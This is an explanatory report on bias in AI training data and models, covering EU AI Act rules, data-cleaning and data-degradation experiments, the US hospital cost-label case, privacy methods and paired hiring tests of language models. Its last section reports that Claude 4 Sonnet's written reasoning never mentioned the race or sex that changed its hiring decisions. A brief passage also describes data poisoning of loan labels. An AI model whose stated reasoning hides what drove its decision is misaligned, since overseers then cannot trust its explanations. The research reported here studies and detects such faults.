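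Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will make much of this work compulsory for high-risk systems, from December 2027 for those used in hiring and credit. Providers must address where their training, validation and testing data came from, how they prepared and labelled them, what the data are supposed to measure, and what gaps could prevent compliance. They must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where deployers will use the system.

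Article 10 would cover nearly every check on the bank's loan data, including what the label measures. However, it sets no numerical thresholds, such as how many women over 60 the dataset needs or how large a difference in missing values is acceptable. Ceccon and colleagues complain that such vague rules create legal uncertainty for developers, because nobody has defined what counts as a sufficient effort to find bias.

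Technical standards could supply some of the detail. The international ISO/IEC 5259 series deals with data quality for machine learning. Its first five parts, published in 2024 and 2025, cover terminology, quality measures, management requirements, a process framework and governance. The series is voluntary, and following it does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the AI Act.

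Only harmonised European standards can do that, once the European Commission has published their references in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have two relevant drafts, prEN 18283 on managing bias and prEN 18284 on the quality and governance of datasets. The Commission cited delays to the standards as one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk requirements. Without a harmonised standard, each provider has to choose its own thresholds and be ready to defend them.

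### Experiments that degrade training data

Thresholds would be easier to choose if developers knew which data faults do the most harm. Researchers study this by deliberately adding faults to training data, training a model on that data and testing it on data without the added faults.

In *On the Impact of Data Quality on Image Classification Fairness*, Barry, Han and Demartini (2023) describe an early experiment on four sets of pictures, two of them specialised (clothing and grains of rice). They damaged the data for one class of picture at a time. On the specialised sets, when only 33% of that class's labels were correct, one type of model was 59 percentage points less accurate for that class than for the others. When they instead cut the class to a third of its normal share, the difference was only one point. The two kinds of damage had more similar effects on the two sets with a wider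 variety of pictures. The classes were kinds of object, so the experiment provides little evidence about discrimination between people.

Ceccon and colleagues ran a similar experiment on data about people, using five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets. In some runs they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In others they kept the whole group but changed 20%, 80% or all of its favourable labels to unfavourable. They trained ten models for each setting and measured the gap between groups in the true positive rate, which is the share of people with a favourable outcome whom the model identifies correctly. The table gives average gaps in percentage points. Proxy strength is the AUC of a model that predicts group membership from the other data.

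| Dataset and trait | Original gap | Group removed | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Crime (local crime rates), race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
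| German (credit), age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, both between men and women. In the income data, changing a fifth of women's favourable labels did as much harm as removing all women's records. A model can often do without a group's records if the same features predict the outcome for everyone. But if the group's labels are wrong, adding more of its records trains the model on more errors.

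Strong proxies make label errors more harmful. If the other fields reveal who is a woman, a model can learn from the wrong labels to give women worse predictions. Without such proxies, it applies what it learned from those labels to everyone, so its performance suffers for both groups and the gap between them grows less. COMPAS and Folktables had the weakest proxies, and even changing every favourable label did not significantly widen their gaps. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies one by one, label errors had less effect.

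The experiment does not show that representativeness is unimportant. Only 14% of the people in the skin images had dark skin, so removing their images changed the training data little. Almost half of the X-ray data came from female patients, and removing those data had a significant effect. The experiment also did not test whether adding many more records from a small group would help. The test data were random samples of the original datasets, and any faults in their labels would distort the measured gaps.

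Ceccon and colleagues go further and suggest that leaving a group out can be better than including it with faulty labels. When 20% of the favourable labels were changed, leaving the group out reduced the average gap in six of the eight comparisons. But most of these reductions were small compared with the variation between runs, so the evidence is weak. Their practical advice is more convincing. They recommend that developers with only a few reliable records about a group use them to test the model instead of training it. They also warn against treating their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

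It is unclear how far these findings apply to language models. Their training text has no column for sex or ethnicity, and a model first learns to predict the next word rather than an outcome such as loan default. An evaluator can check how often and in what context the text mentions a group, but the effect of that text on a hiring or lending decision also depends on later training and the deployer's instructions.

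### Experiments that clean training data

Damaged data can widen gaps between groups, but Guha and colleagues found that automated cleaning also widened them more often than it narrowed them. They trained 26,400 models on five datasets about income, credit and heart disease. They used standard methods to fill in missing values, replace extreme values, and reverse the labels that Cleanlab flagged. They compared the results with those of models trained on the uncleaned data.

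Filling in missing values left fairness unchanged in about half of the configurations, meaning combinations of dataset, model, repair method and fairness measure. The gap in true positive rates widened in 37% of configurations and narrowed in 15%, while the gap in precision widened in 22% and narrowed in 31%. The bank example shows one way the gap in true positive rates could widen. If the bank gives all 45 women without a recorded income the average income, its model can no longer use income to tell the good risks among them from the bad. Only 5% of the men have no recorded income.

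Replacing extreme values did more harm than good. It reduced accuracy in nearly half of the configurations. It widened the gap in true positive rates in 49% of them and narrowed it in only 4%. The methods probably flagged many correct values as outliers. An unusually high income, for example, may be real.

Correcting labels had the strongest effects, but whether it made outcomes fairer depended on the measure. It improved accuracy in over 60% of configurations and narrowed the gap in true positive rates in 81%. But it widened the gap in precision in 48% and the gap in selection rates in more than 75%. A bank that checked only true positive rates would usually call the cleaning a success and miss the wider gap in selection rates.

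Nobody had a correct version of the five datasets, so Guha and colleagues could not tell whether a label they reversed had really been wrong. They also left the test labels unchanged to keep the results comparable. The improvements therefore show better agreement with the recorded outcomes, which may not be the true ones.

For the same reason, they could not establish whether errors are more common in disadvantaged groups. Missing values, which are easy to count, were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons, but Cleanlab usually flagged a larger share of the labels in the privileged group. Either label errors are no more common in the disadvantaged group, or Cleanlab is worse at finding them there.

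When Guha and colleagues compared groups defined by two traits, such as white men and Black women, filling in missing values narrowed the gap in precision in 52% of configurations and widened it in 6%. A developer who compared groups only by sex or only by race would have underestimated this benefit.

Choosing the cleaning method carefully can avoid most of the harm to fairness. The study covered 60 combinations of dataset, trait, type of error and fairness measure. In 53 of them, at least one cleaning method did not make fairness worse, and in 30, at least one improved it. Only 17 had a method that improved both fairness and accuracy. When a categorical value was missing, such as an unrecorded occupation, treating "missing" as a separate category worked best, because the model could then learn from the fact that the value was missing.

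Cleaning data is not always worthwhile, even when accuracy is the only goal. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning*, a survey by Whang, Roh and colleagues (2021), reports that correcting well-defined errors before training does not necessarily improve a model. To evaluate the data, a developer therefore has to train models on both the original and the cleaned versions and compare how they perform.

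### Can a data score predict discrimination?

A score that predicted discrimination from the data alone would save developers that work. Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile, which consists of three numbers. Two are the representation difference and the AUC for proxies. The third, the separation difference, is meant to detect biased labels without any outside information. To calculate it for the loan data, the bank would train a model to score borrowers and measure four probabilities:

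- that a man who repaid outscores a man who defaulted, say 0.80
- that a woman who repaid outscores a woman who defaulted, say 0.70
- that a man who repaid outscores a woman who defaulted, say 0.86
- that a woman who repaid outscores a man who defaulted, say 0.64

separation difference = ½ × [(0.80 − 0.70) + (0.86 − 0.64)] = 0.16

A high value means the model is worse at recognising women who repay. Wrong labels could cause this, since some women recorded as defaulters would look just like those who repaid.

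When Ceccon and colleagues deliberately damaged their datasets, each measure rose with the fault it was designed to detect, although the separation difference barely changed for COMPAS. They then compared two datasets. The profile of the Adult data, with marital status as the trait, indicated biased labels and strong proxies, while that of Folktables indicated neither. As the profiles suggested, a model trained on the Adult data had much larger gaps than one trained on Folktables. Removing the strongest proxy narrowed the gaps considerably for Adult but hardly changed the results for Folktables.

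Two datasets are not enough to validate a predictor, and the profile has no thresholds separating acceptable from excessive bias. Ceccon and colleagues also acknowledge that the numbers may not distinguish biased data from accurate records of a real difference between groups. In the loan example, the separation difference could be high because the labels are wrong or because the bank recorded fewer useful facts about women.

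Other studies also find a link between data and outcomes. *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing* compared fairness measures before and after training in 1,600 evaluations on five datasets. The two were roughly linearly related when the size and make-up of the training data changed. This is partly expected because a model trained to reproduce labels will tend to reproduce differences between groups in those labels. Dai et al., in *Assessing the Risk of Discriminatory Bias in Classification Datasets*, generated synthetic biased datasets and found that general characteristics of a dataset could serve as a low-effort indicator of risk.

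But a good dataset score does not guarantee a fair model. *Faces of Fairness* (2025), a study of software that recognises facial expressions, stresses that dataset scores and model scores cannot replace each other. A balanced dataset can still produce an unfair model if the design or training introduces bias, and a developer can train a fair model on a biased dataset, for example by giving some records more weight.

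Model scores can mislead too. One practitioner interviewed for *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) described how 90% accuracy can look good when most of the data belong to one class. In the loan data, a model that approved everyone would be 77% accurate without learning anything. Interviewees also warned that test data too similar to the training data can hide a model's weaknesses.

Data scores are therefore most useful as an early warning. They can help a developer decide which dataset to examine first, or notice that new data differ from the old. The evidence so far does not support using them to approve a system for release.

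### The US hospital algorithm

The best-known case of a faulty label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so many organisations use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the US each year.

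Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used tool at a large academic hospital. They had access to its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health and costs, which outside researchers rarely get. The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The software automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the patients would benefit.

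Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They assumed that equal scores would mean equal health, so the 46.5% figure is not a forecast for any particular replacement model.

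The tool underestimated the needs of Black patients because of its label, the outcome it was trained to predict. The label was the cost of a patient's care, which the hospital used as a measure of how much care the patient needed. Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. The tool predicted costs accurately for both groups, so it reproduced this difference in its estimates of need.

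Most data checks would have missed this problem, because the bills could have been complete, consistent, recent and correct without measuring need. Adding more Black patients to the data would not have helped either, because their costs would have been low for the same reason.

Simple comparisons between groups would not have revealed the tool's bias against Black patients. The average Black patient cost $8,442 a year and the average white patient $7,540, so the label did not appear to put Black patients at a disadvantage. Black patients also made up about 12% of the patients but 17.7% of those selected. That gives an impact ratio of roughly 0.6 for white patients, so an auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have concluded that the tool disadvantaged white patients.

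Checking what the label measured would have revealed the problem, since the hospital's records contained diagnoses as well as costs. Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses, 58% more than white patients' 1.2, but their costs were only 12% higher. This comparison is crude because some illnesses cost far more to treat than others. But it would have been enough to justify comparing the costs of equally sick patients, which did not require training a model.

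Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, give a procedure for this. An organisation first writes down the ideal target, here the need for care, and then finds out which variable the software predicts. The second step can be surprisingly difficult. In their example, the team using the software knows only that it predicts "risk", and the evaluator learns from the developer's promotional material that this means costs over the next year. The evaluator then checks whether people with the same score have the same needs, regardless of group. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a similar question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate measure of patients' needs.

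Representation checks do work for some other faults. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. They had the right target but performed poorly for Black patients, probably because their developers had relied mainly on data from white patients. However, the *Playbook* reports from experience that a wrong target is a far more common cause of bias. It reports the same problem in finance, where income is used as a proxy for creditworthiness, and in criminal justice, where arrests are used as a proxy for crime.

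*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. But according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with one that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which reduced the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure.

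Where no better label is available, a developer can still choose the inputs carefully. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the hospital case and challenges the common advice to give a model all the available data. When the label is biased, additional inputs can help a model predict the bias. The bias evaluation checklist describes a stroke model whose predictors included sinusitis, accidental injury and colon cancer screening. These are irrelevant to stroke but show that a patient uses a lot of health care. A model with such inputs may perform differently for people who see doctors often and people who rarely do.

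## Privacy and security features: experiments and legal rules

Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the hospital algorithm because the hospital had recorded its patients' race. Many organisations keep no such records, often for good reasons. A recruiter who doesn't know an applicant's religion cannot hold it against them, and an employer that keeps no list of disabled employees cannot leak one. But missing records can hide discrimination. Suppose the retailer in the earlier example deletes the names and sex of its 200 applicants and then invites 90 of them to interview. It may have invited 45 men and 45 women, an impact ratio of 1, or 60 men and 30 women, a ratio of 0.5. The number of invitations alone doesn't show which happened. The same problem weakens the hiring audits that New York City requires.

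Finding proxies also requires data about groups. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) gives the example of a public agency that looks for students who claim a higher grant by falsely registering away from home. The agency's system uses each student's age, type of education and distance from their parents' house. Together these may reveal ethnicity, even though none states it directly, and the agency can check this only by comparing them with the students' actual ethnicity. In the Dutch case behind the example, the auditors had no data on ethnicity. They tested groups that discrimination law does not protect, which could give only a first impression.

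### Article 4a of the AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle bans the use of special category data. These include ethnic origin, religion, disability and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, so a European employer can compare men and women more easily than ethnic groups. The ban does not apply to a person's data if they explicitly consent to its use. In many situations, however, van Bekkum doubts that consent would be valid, because the organisation has much more power than the person it asks. A job applicant, for instance, may not feel free to refuse.

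The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the AI Act's exception for work on bias in Article 10(5) with a broader one in Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may now process special category data as far as strictly necessary for the bias checks in Article 10. Deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, may process such data as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

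Anyone using the exception must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the purpose.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and state-of-the-art measures protect them, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
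- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

Van Bekkum, drawing on rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, concludes that strict necessity requires a provider to define precisely which bias it is looking for and to choose the least intrusive suitable method. This often means using a sample instead of the full dataset. A statistical power calculation can show how large the sample must be. The earlier example required about 390 people per group, so a bank looking for a similar gap would struggle to justify collecting the ethnicity of 100,000 customers.

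Article 10(5) had similar conditions but covered only providers of high-risk systems. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) criticised this limit when the exception was still a draft. Van Bekkum gives the example of a Dutch dating app that had to correct its algorithm under discrimination law but could not use the exception, because dating apps are not high-risk systems. Such an app can use Article 4a. The regulation gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits and licences.

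Article 4a is in a part of the Act that already applies, so providers can start using the exception for their checks now. If the exception had stayed in Article 10, the postponement of the high-risk requirements would have delayed it too.

A retailer that finds an ethnic gap in its CV scorer's results is not allowed to pass its applicants' ethnicity to the provider, who could fix the model. The retailer could probably share overall selection rates, which do not identify anyone. The ban on access by other parties also makes it unclear whether an outside auditor may see the records.

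The GDPR also requires a separate legal basis for any use of personal data. Van Bekkum thought the most plausible basis for providers of high-risk systems was their legal obligation to look for bias. Article 4a expressly creates no such obligation for deployers and providers of other systems, so they will probably need another basis, such as a legitimate interest, which gives people a right to object. If many people in one group objected, the remaining data might no longer be representative.

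### Objections to the wider exception

In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the extension in principle, accepting that undetected bias could do more harm than the extra processing. But for systems that are not high-risk, they wanted the exception to apply only where bias could have sufficiently serious effects. They also objected that the European Commission's proposal had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

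The Council and the European Parliament met some of these demands. They restored the strict necessity requirement, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They also listed the types of harm that justify the processing and clarified that the wider exception creates no duty to look for bias. They did not add an explicit threshold for how serious the harm must be.

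Civil society groups opposed the exception more strongly. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights organisations including Amnesty International, warns that it could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It also argues that pseudonymisation is weak protection, because AI tools can re-identify people from detailed records even without their names. The paper adds that regulators may find it harder to notice misuse in systems outside the high-risk category, because most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply to them. Data protection authorities can still investigate, but they would first need to learn that the processing was taking place.

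According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, the Commission and the European Data Protection Board have been preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, which would cover bias detection among other topics.

### Inferring group membership

An organisation that has no data on group membership can estimate it. First names often indicate sex, and surnames and addresses carry information about ethnicity. A common method combines surname and address using Bayes' rule. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and the rest to group A. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3% of all members of group B and 1% of all members of group A. The chance that the applicant belongs to group B is then

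(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67%

This assumes that surnames and addresses are unrelated within each group. The population statistics must also fit the people the system assesses. In the student grant example, van Bekkum notes that public figures on ethnicity by postcode would probably not be representative, because they cover all residents, not just students with a grant.

Wrong guesses about group membership usually make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose 800 applicants belong to group A and 200 to group B, and the auditor guesses correctly for 90% of group A and 70% of group B. The auditor then assigns 220 people to group B, of whom 80 really belong to group A.

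| | True groups | Inferred groups |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, group A | 400/800 = 50% | 381/780 = 49% |
| Selection rate, group B | 70/200 = 35% | 89/220 = 40% |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The system fails the four-fifths rule, but the audit based on guesses shows that it passes. If the auditor knows how often the guesses are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to who gets selected, a simple formula corrects the result:

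measured gap = true gap × (share of inferred A who are A + share of inferred B who are B − 1)

Here the expression in brackets is 0.92 + 0.64 − 1 = 0.56, so the true gap of 15 percentage points appears as about 8.

The formula fails if the system responds to names. Suppose the system selects 25% of the group B applicants whose names are typical of their group, but 58% of those whose names are not. Group B's overall selection rate is still 35%, but the audit would show an impact ratio of 0.67, making the gap look slightly larger than it is. To find out whether the audit overstates or understates the gap, the auditor needs to know the true group of at least a sample of applicants.

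In the EU, inferring sensitive data is also subject to the legal restrictions. Van Bekkum lists inference among the ways of collecting such data, alongside asking people directly and inviting them to donate their data.

### Audits on encrypted data and cryptographic proofs

Cryptography can let an auditor calculate selection rates without seeing anyone's group. In one method, secret sharing, each applicant writes down 1 if they belong to group B and 0 if they don't. Their device splits this number into two random-looking parts, sending one to the employer and the other to an independent body. The parts add up to the original number, ignoring any hundreds. For three applicants whom the system selected, the parts might be:

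| Applicant | True value | Employer's part | Independent body's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| 2 | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Total, ignoring hundreds | 2 | 24 | 78 |

Neither part reveals anything by itself. The employer and the independent body each add up their own column and exchange only the totals. The two totals sum to 102, or 2 after dropping the hundred, so two of the three selected applicants belong to group B. Repeating the calculation for all applicants gives the selection rate.

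Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets an organisation calculate with data it cannot read, and only the holder of the key can decrypt the result. Both methods protect individual records but depend on applicants stating their group truthfully. Secret sharing also fails if the two organisations combine their parts. Article 4a mentions neither method, so it is unclear whether holding an unreadable part of someone's data counts as access by another party.

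A zero-knowledge proof protects the model instead. The provider publishes a digital fingerprint that commits it to one version of the model. It then produces a proof that this version has, for example, an impact ratio of at least 0.8 on an agreed dataset. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model, which helps when a provider refuses an audit to protect trade secrets. But the proof covers only the chosen measure and dataset, so it does not establish that the labels are right or that the dataset resembles the deployer's applicants. It also does not show that the deployer uses the same version of the model, unless each decision comes with its own proof.

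Even correct totals can reveal personal information about individuals. Suppose an employer invites one more applicant, and the audit's count of selected members of group B rises from 40 one week to 41 the next. Anyone who knows who that applicant is can infer that they belong to group B.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to results, so that one person's record makes little difference to what others see. A calculation M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

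P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy, including one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, a result can become at most about 11% more likely, and if ε is 1, at most about 2.7 times as likely. A looser version, common in model training, also allows a tiny probability, δ, of exceeding this limit.

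For a count, the standard method of differential privacy adds noise that averages 1/ε in size, or 10 people if ε is 0.1. In a group of 1,000 applicants of whom 400 were selected, an error of 10 changes the selection rate by one percentage point. In a group of 50 of whom 20 were selected, it changes the rate from 40% to 20% or 60%. The same noise can therefore make an audit useless for small groups, which are already the hardest to test.

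Developers can also train a model with differential privacy, which makes it hard to work out from the model whether a particular person's record was in the training data. During training, each record shifts the model's internal numbers to fit that record better. Differentially private training limits the size of each shift, which is known as clipping, and then adds random noise.

Clipping, which caps how much each record can change a model during training, can favour the majority. Suppose 90 men's records would each raise a number in the model by 1, while 10 women's records would each lower it by 9. Without clipping, each group's total is 90, so the two cancel out. If each record's change is capped at 2, the women's total falls to 20 while the men's stays at 90. The model then fits the men better, even though the same cap applies to everyone.

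### Experiments on who loses accuracy

In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported in *Differential privacy has disparate impact on model accuracy* that differentially private training reduced accuracy most for under-represented groups. In one experiment, a model that classified faces by gender lost more accuracy on dark-skinned faces than on light-skinned ones.

Later work often finds the same pattern and offers ways to reduce it. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) examines methods that limit how much each training example can change the model and adjust that limit during training. If the limit falls too low, the model learns less from minority groups and from groups it easily confuses. Setting a minimum for the limit significantly improved accuracy for the class with the lowest accuracy. None of the alternatives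 tested had both higher overall performance and a smaller disparity.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect small groups to lose more. The review *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives a lower bound on unfairness proportional to 1/(ε√(np)), where n is the size of the dataset and p is the group's share of it. The bound is about 3.2 times as high for a group that makes up 5% of the data as for one that makes up 50%. Halving ε, which strengthens privacy, doubles the bound for both groups.

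The same review reproduces results by Pannekoek and Spigler on the Adult income data, with the privacy parameter ε set to 0.1. They compared standard training, private training, training that penalises unequal results, and a combination of the last two.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Standard | 84.1% | 13.1 |
| Neural network | Private | 84.0% | 13.6 |
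| Neural network | Fair | 79.3% | 5.7 |
| Neural network | Private and fair | 83.0% | 4.8 |
| Logistic regression | Standard | 83.8% | 15.8 |
| Logistic regression | Private | 62.6% | 8.8 |
| Logistic regression | Fair | 77.4% | 1.0 |
| Logistic regression | Private and fair | 74.9% | 0.3 |

Privacy protection alone hardly changed the neural network's accuracy or its gap. It made logistic regression, a simpler model, far less accurate, and the results varied widely between runs. The smallest gap in the table is less impressive than it looks, because about three-quarters of the people in the dataset have low incomes. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would match that accuracy and have no gap. These figures don't show whether one group lost more accuracy than the other.

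*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) combined private training with several methods for making models fairer. Accuracy fell most for the subgroups the paper classes as privileged, so small or disadvantaged groups do not always lose most. How much accuracy each subgroup lost also depended on the fairness method. Overall performance looked acceptable, so a developer who checked only average accuracy would have missed that the models learned almost nothing for some subgroups. Privacy risk fell for every subgroup.

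Minority records can also need more protection. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits by planting a record in the training data and measuring how well an observer could detect its presence. The measured lower bound on ε was 1.145 when the record belonged to a minority subgroup and 0.043 when it belonged to a majority subgroup. Some result was therefore at least 3.1 times as likely with the minority record present as without it, compared with at least 1.04 times for the majority record. A defence that removed the most exposed records therefore removed more minority records, and the model became worse at classifying those subgroups. The effect was weaker when the subgroups were closer in size. The images did not show people, but the same conflict between privacy and accuracy could arise wherever a model memorises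 unusual records.

Synthetic data, which Article 4a treats as a possible substitute for real data, can have similar problems. A program learns the patterns in real records and generates artificial ones, and Van Bekkum points out that the provider may need real sensitive data to build that program. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that modelling each group separately generally made the quality of synthetic data more equal across groups. With strong differential privacy, however, this approach produced worse data for the minority when the groups differed in size. Privacy had no visible effect on MST, a simple generator whose other errors were larger. A provider who wants to test for bias on synthetic data should therefore first check whether the data represent the smaller groups accurately, which again requires some real data.

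### Tampered training data

Security features protect against people who deliberately change the data or the model. Tampering with training data, known as data poisoning, can harm one group without much effect on overall results. In the bank example, 300 of the 1,000 loans went to women. If someone changed the labels of 30 women from "repaid" to "default", the recorded default rate would rise from 30% to 40% for women, but only from 23% to 26% overall. The earlier experiments with corrupted labels show how much harm such changes can do.

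Access control limits who can edit the records. A provenance record describes where the data came from and what happened to them, and can include a digital fingerprint of each approved version. If the file changes later, its fingerprint will no longer match the recorded one. A log shows which account made each change and when, so an investigator could trace the 30 altered labels and restore the originals. The investigator would need to know the borrowers' sex, though, to notice that all 30 labels belonged to women.

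These features protect only against changes made after the bank has approved the data. If a supplier delivers poisoned records, their fingerprint will still match, though the provenance record can identify which other datasets came from the same supplier. The features also do not help with honest mistakes, such as the hospital algorithm's use of cost as its label.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover deliberate tampering as well as bias that develops in use. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), an analysis of those requirements, lists data poisoning alongside feedback loops, in which a system's own decisions shape its future data and reinforce a bias. Under the Digital Omnibus, high-risk systems that also fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if they satisfy certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience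 Act. A provider could meet the cybersecurity requirements this way without comparing the system's results between groups.

Logs also protect the people whose sensitive data an organisation uses to look for bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) sets out compliance questions for hiring software. They include whether logs record every access to special category data, so that the organisation can detect unauthorised viewing, and whether it has a written procedure for deleting the data. Such controls make it safer to collect the data needed to test for discrimination.

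### Which features can reveal discrimination

| Feature | Can it reveal a gap between groups? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Special category data under Article 4a | Yes, if someone compares the groups | Conditions limit misuse of the data |
| Inferred group membership | Roughly, with errors in either direction | Spares people from stating their group |
| Calculation on encrypted data | Yes, through group totals | Hides individual records |
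| Zero-knowledge proof | Only on the chosen measure and dataset | Hides the model |
| Differential privacy | No, and it can obscure gaps for small groups | Limits what results reveal about a person |
| Provenance records, access control and logs | No, but they can expose tampering that caused a gap | Deter and trace unauthorised changes |

Every method in the table that can reveal a gap works only if someone looks for one. Article 4a allows deployers to look but does not require them to.

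## Controlled tests of finished models

Testers can check a working model for discrimination using invented applicants, so they do not need to collect anyone's ethnicity. In a paired test, the model receives two applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, usually the name. If the outcomes differ consistently across many pairs, the model is responding to that sign.

### From field experiments to language models

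Economists developed the paired test to study human employers, as *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recounts. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs. Those with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Researchers later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a smaller gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer.

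In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each of about 6,000 real job adverts, then prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview.

Suppose the advert is for a customer service job. Greg Baker and Jamal Jones are both 27, have the same degree and grades, and have spent two years at the same shop. The tester submits each profile in a separate prompt, and the model accepts Greg and rejects Jamal. One such pair proves little, because the model may be reacting to something else about the name. The tester therefore counts the pairs in which the two answers differ. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 953 of 24,024 pairs favoured the white name and 443 favoured the Black name:

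gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this, using only the pairs with different answers:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

A value above 3.84 would occur in about one test in 20 if the model favoured neither group, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. For GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, the counts were 871 and 904, and χ² was only 0.6. Its answer changed with the name in 7% of pairs, but almost equally often in each direction.

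A gap in percentage points means little without the selection rate. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of applicants, so its gap corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.98. In Boston and Chicago, employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black names. The gap there was 3.2 points, not much larger than GPT-3.5-turbo's, but the impact ratio was about 0.67.

### Hiring tests that disagree on direction

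GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names. Of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine gaps were no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues think developers' efforts to align newer models caused the reversal. But GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023, so the evidence for a general change between generations is weak.

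Realistic details can bring out race and gender gaps that simple prompts miss. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models not to discriminate, and in simple hiring tests the gaps almost disappeared. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, and every gap favoured Black or female candidates. For the open model Mistral Small 24B, adding the company details raised the race gap from 2 to 11 points.

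Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. They reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by finding a model's internal signals that distinguish the groups and setting them to a neutral midpoint. This requires access to the model's internal workings, which most employers using a commercial model do not have.

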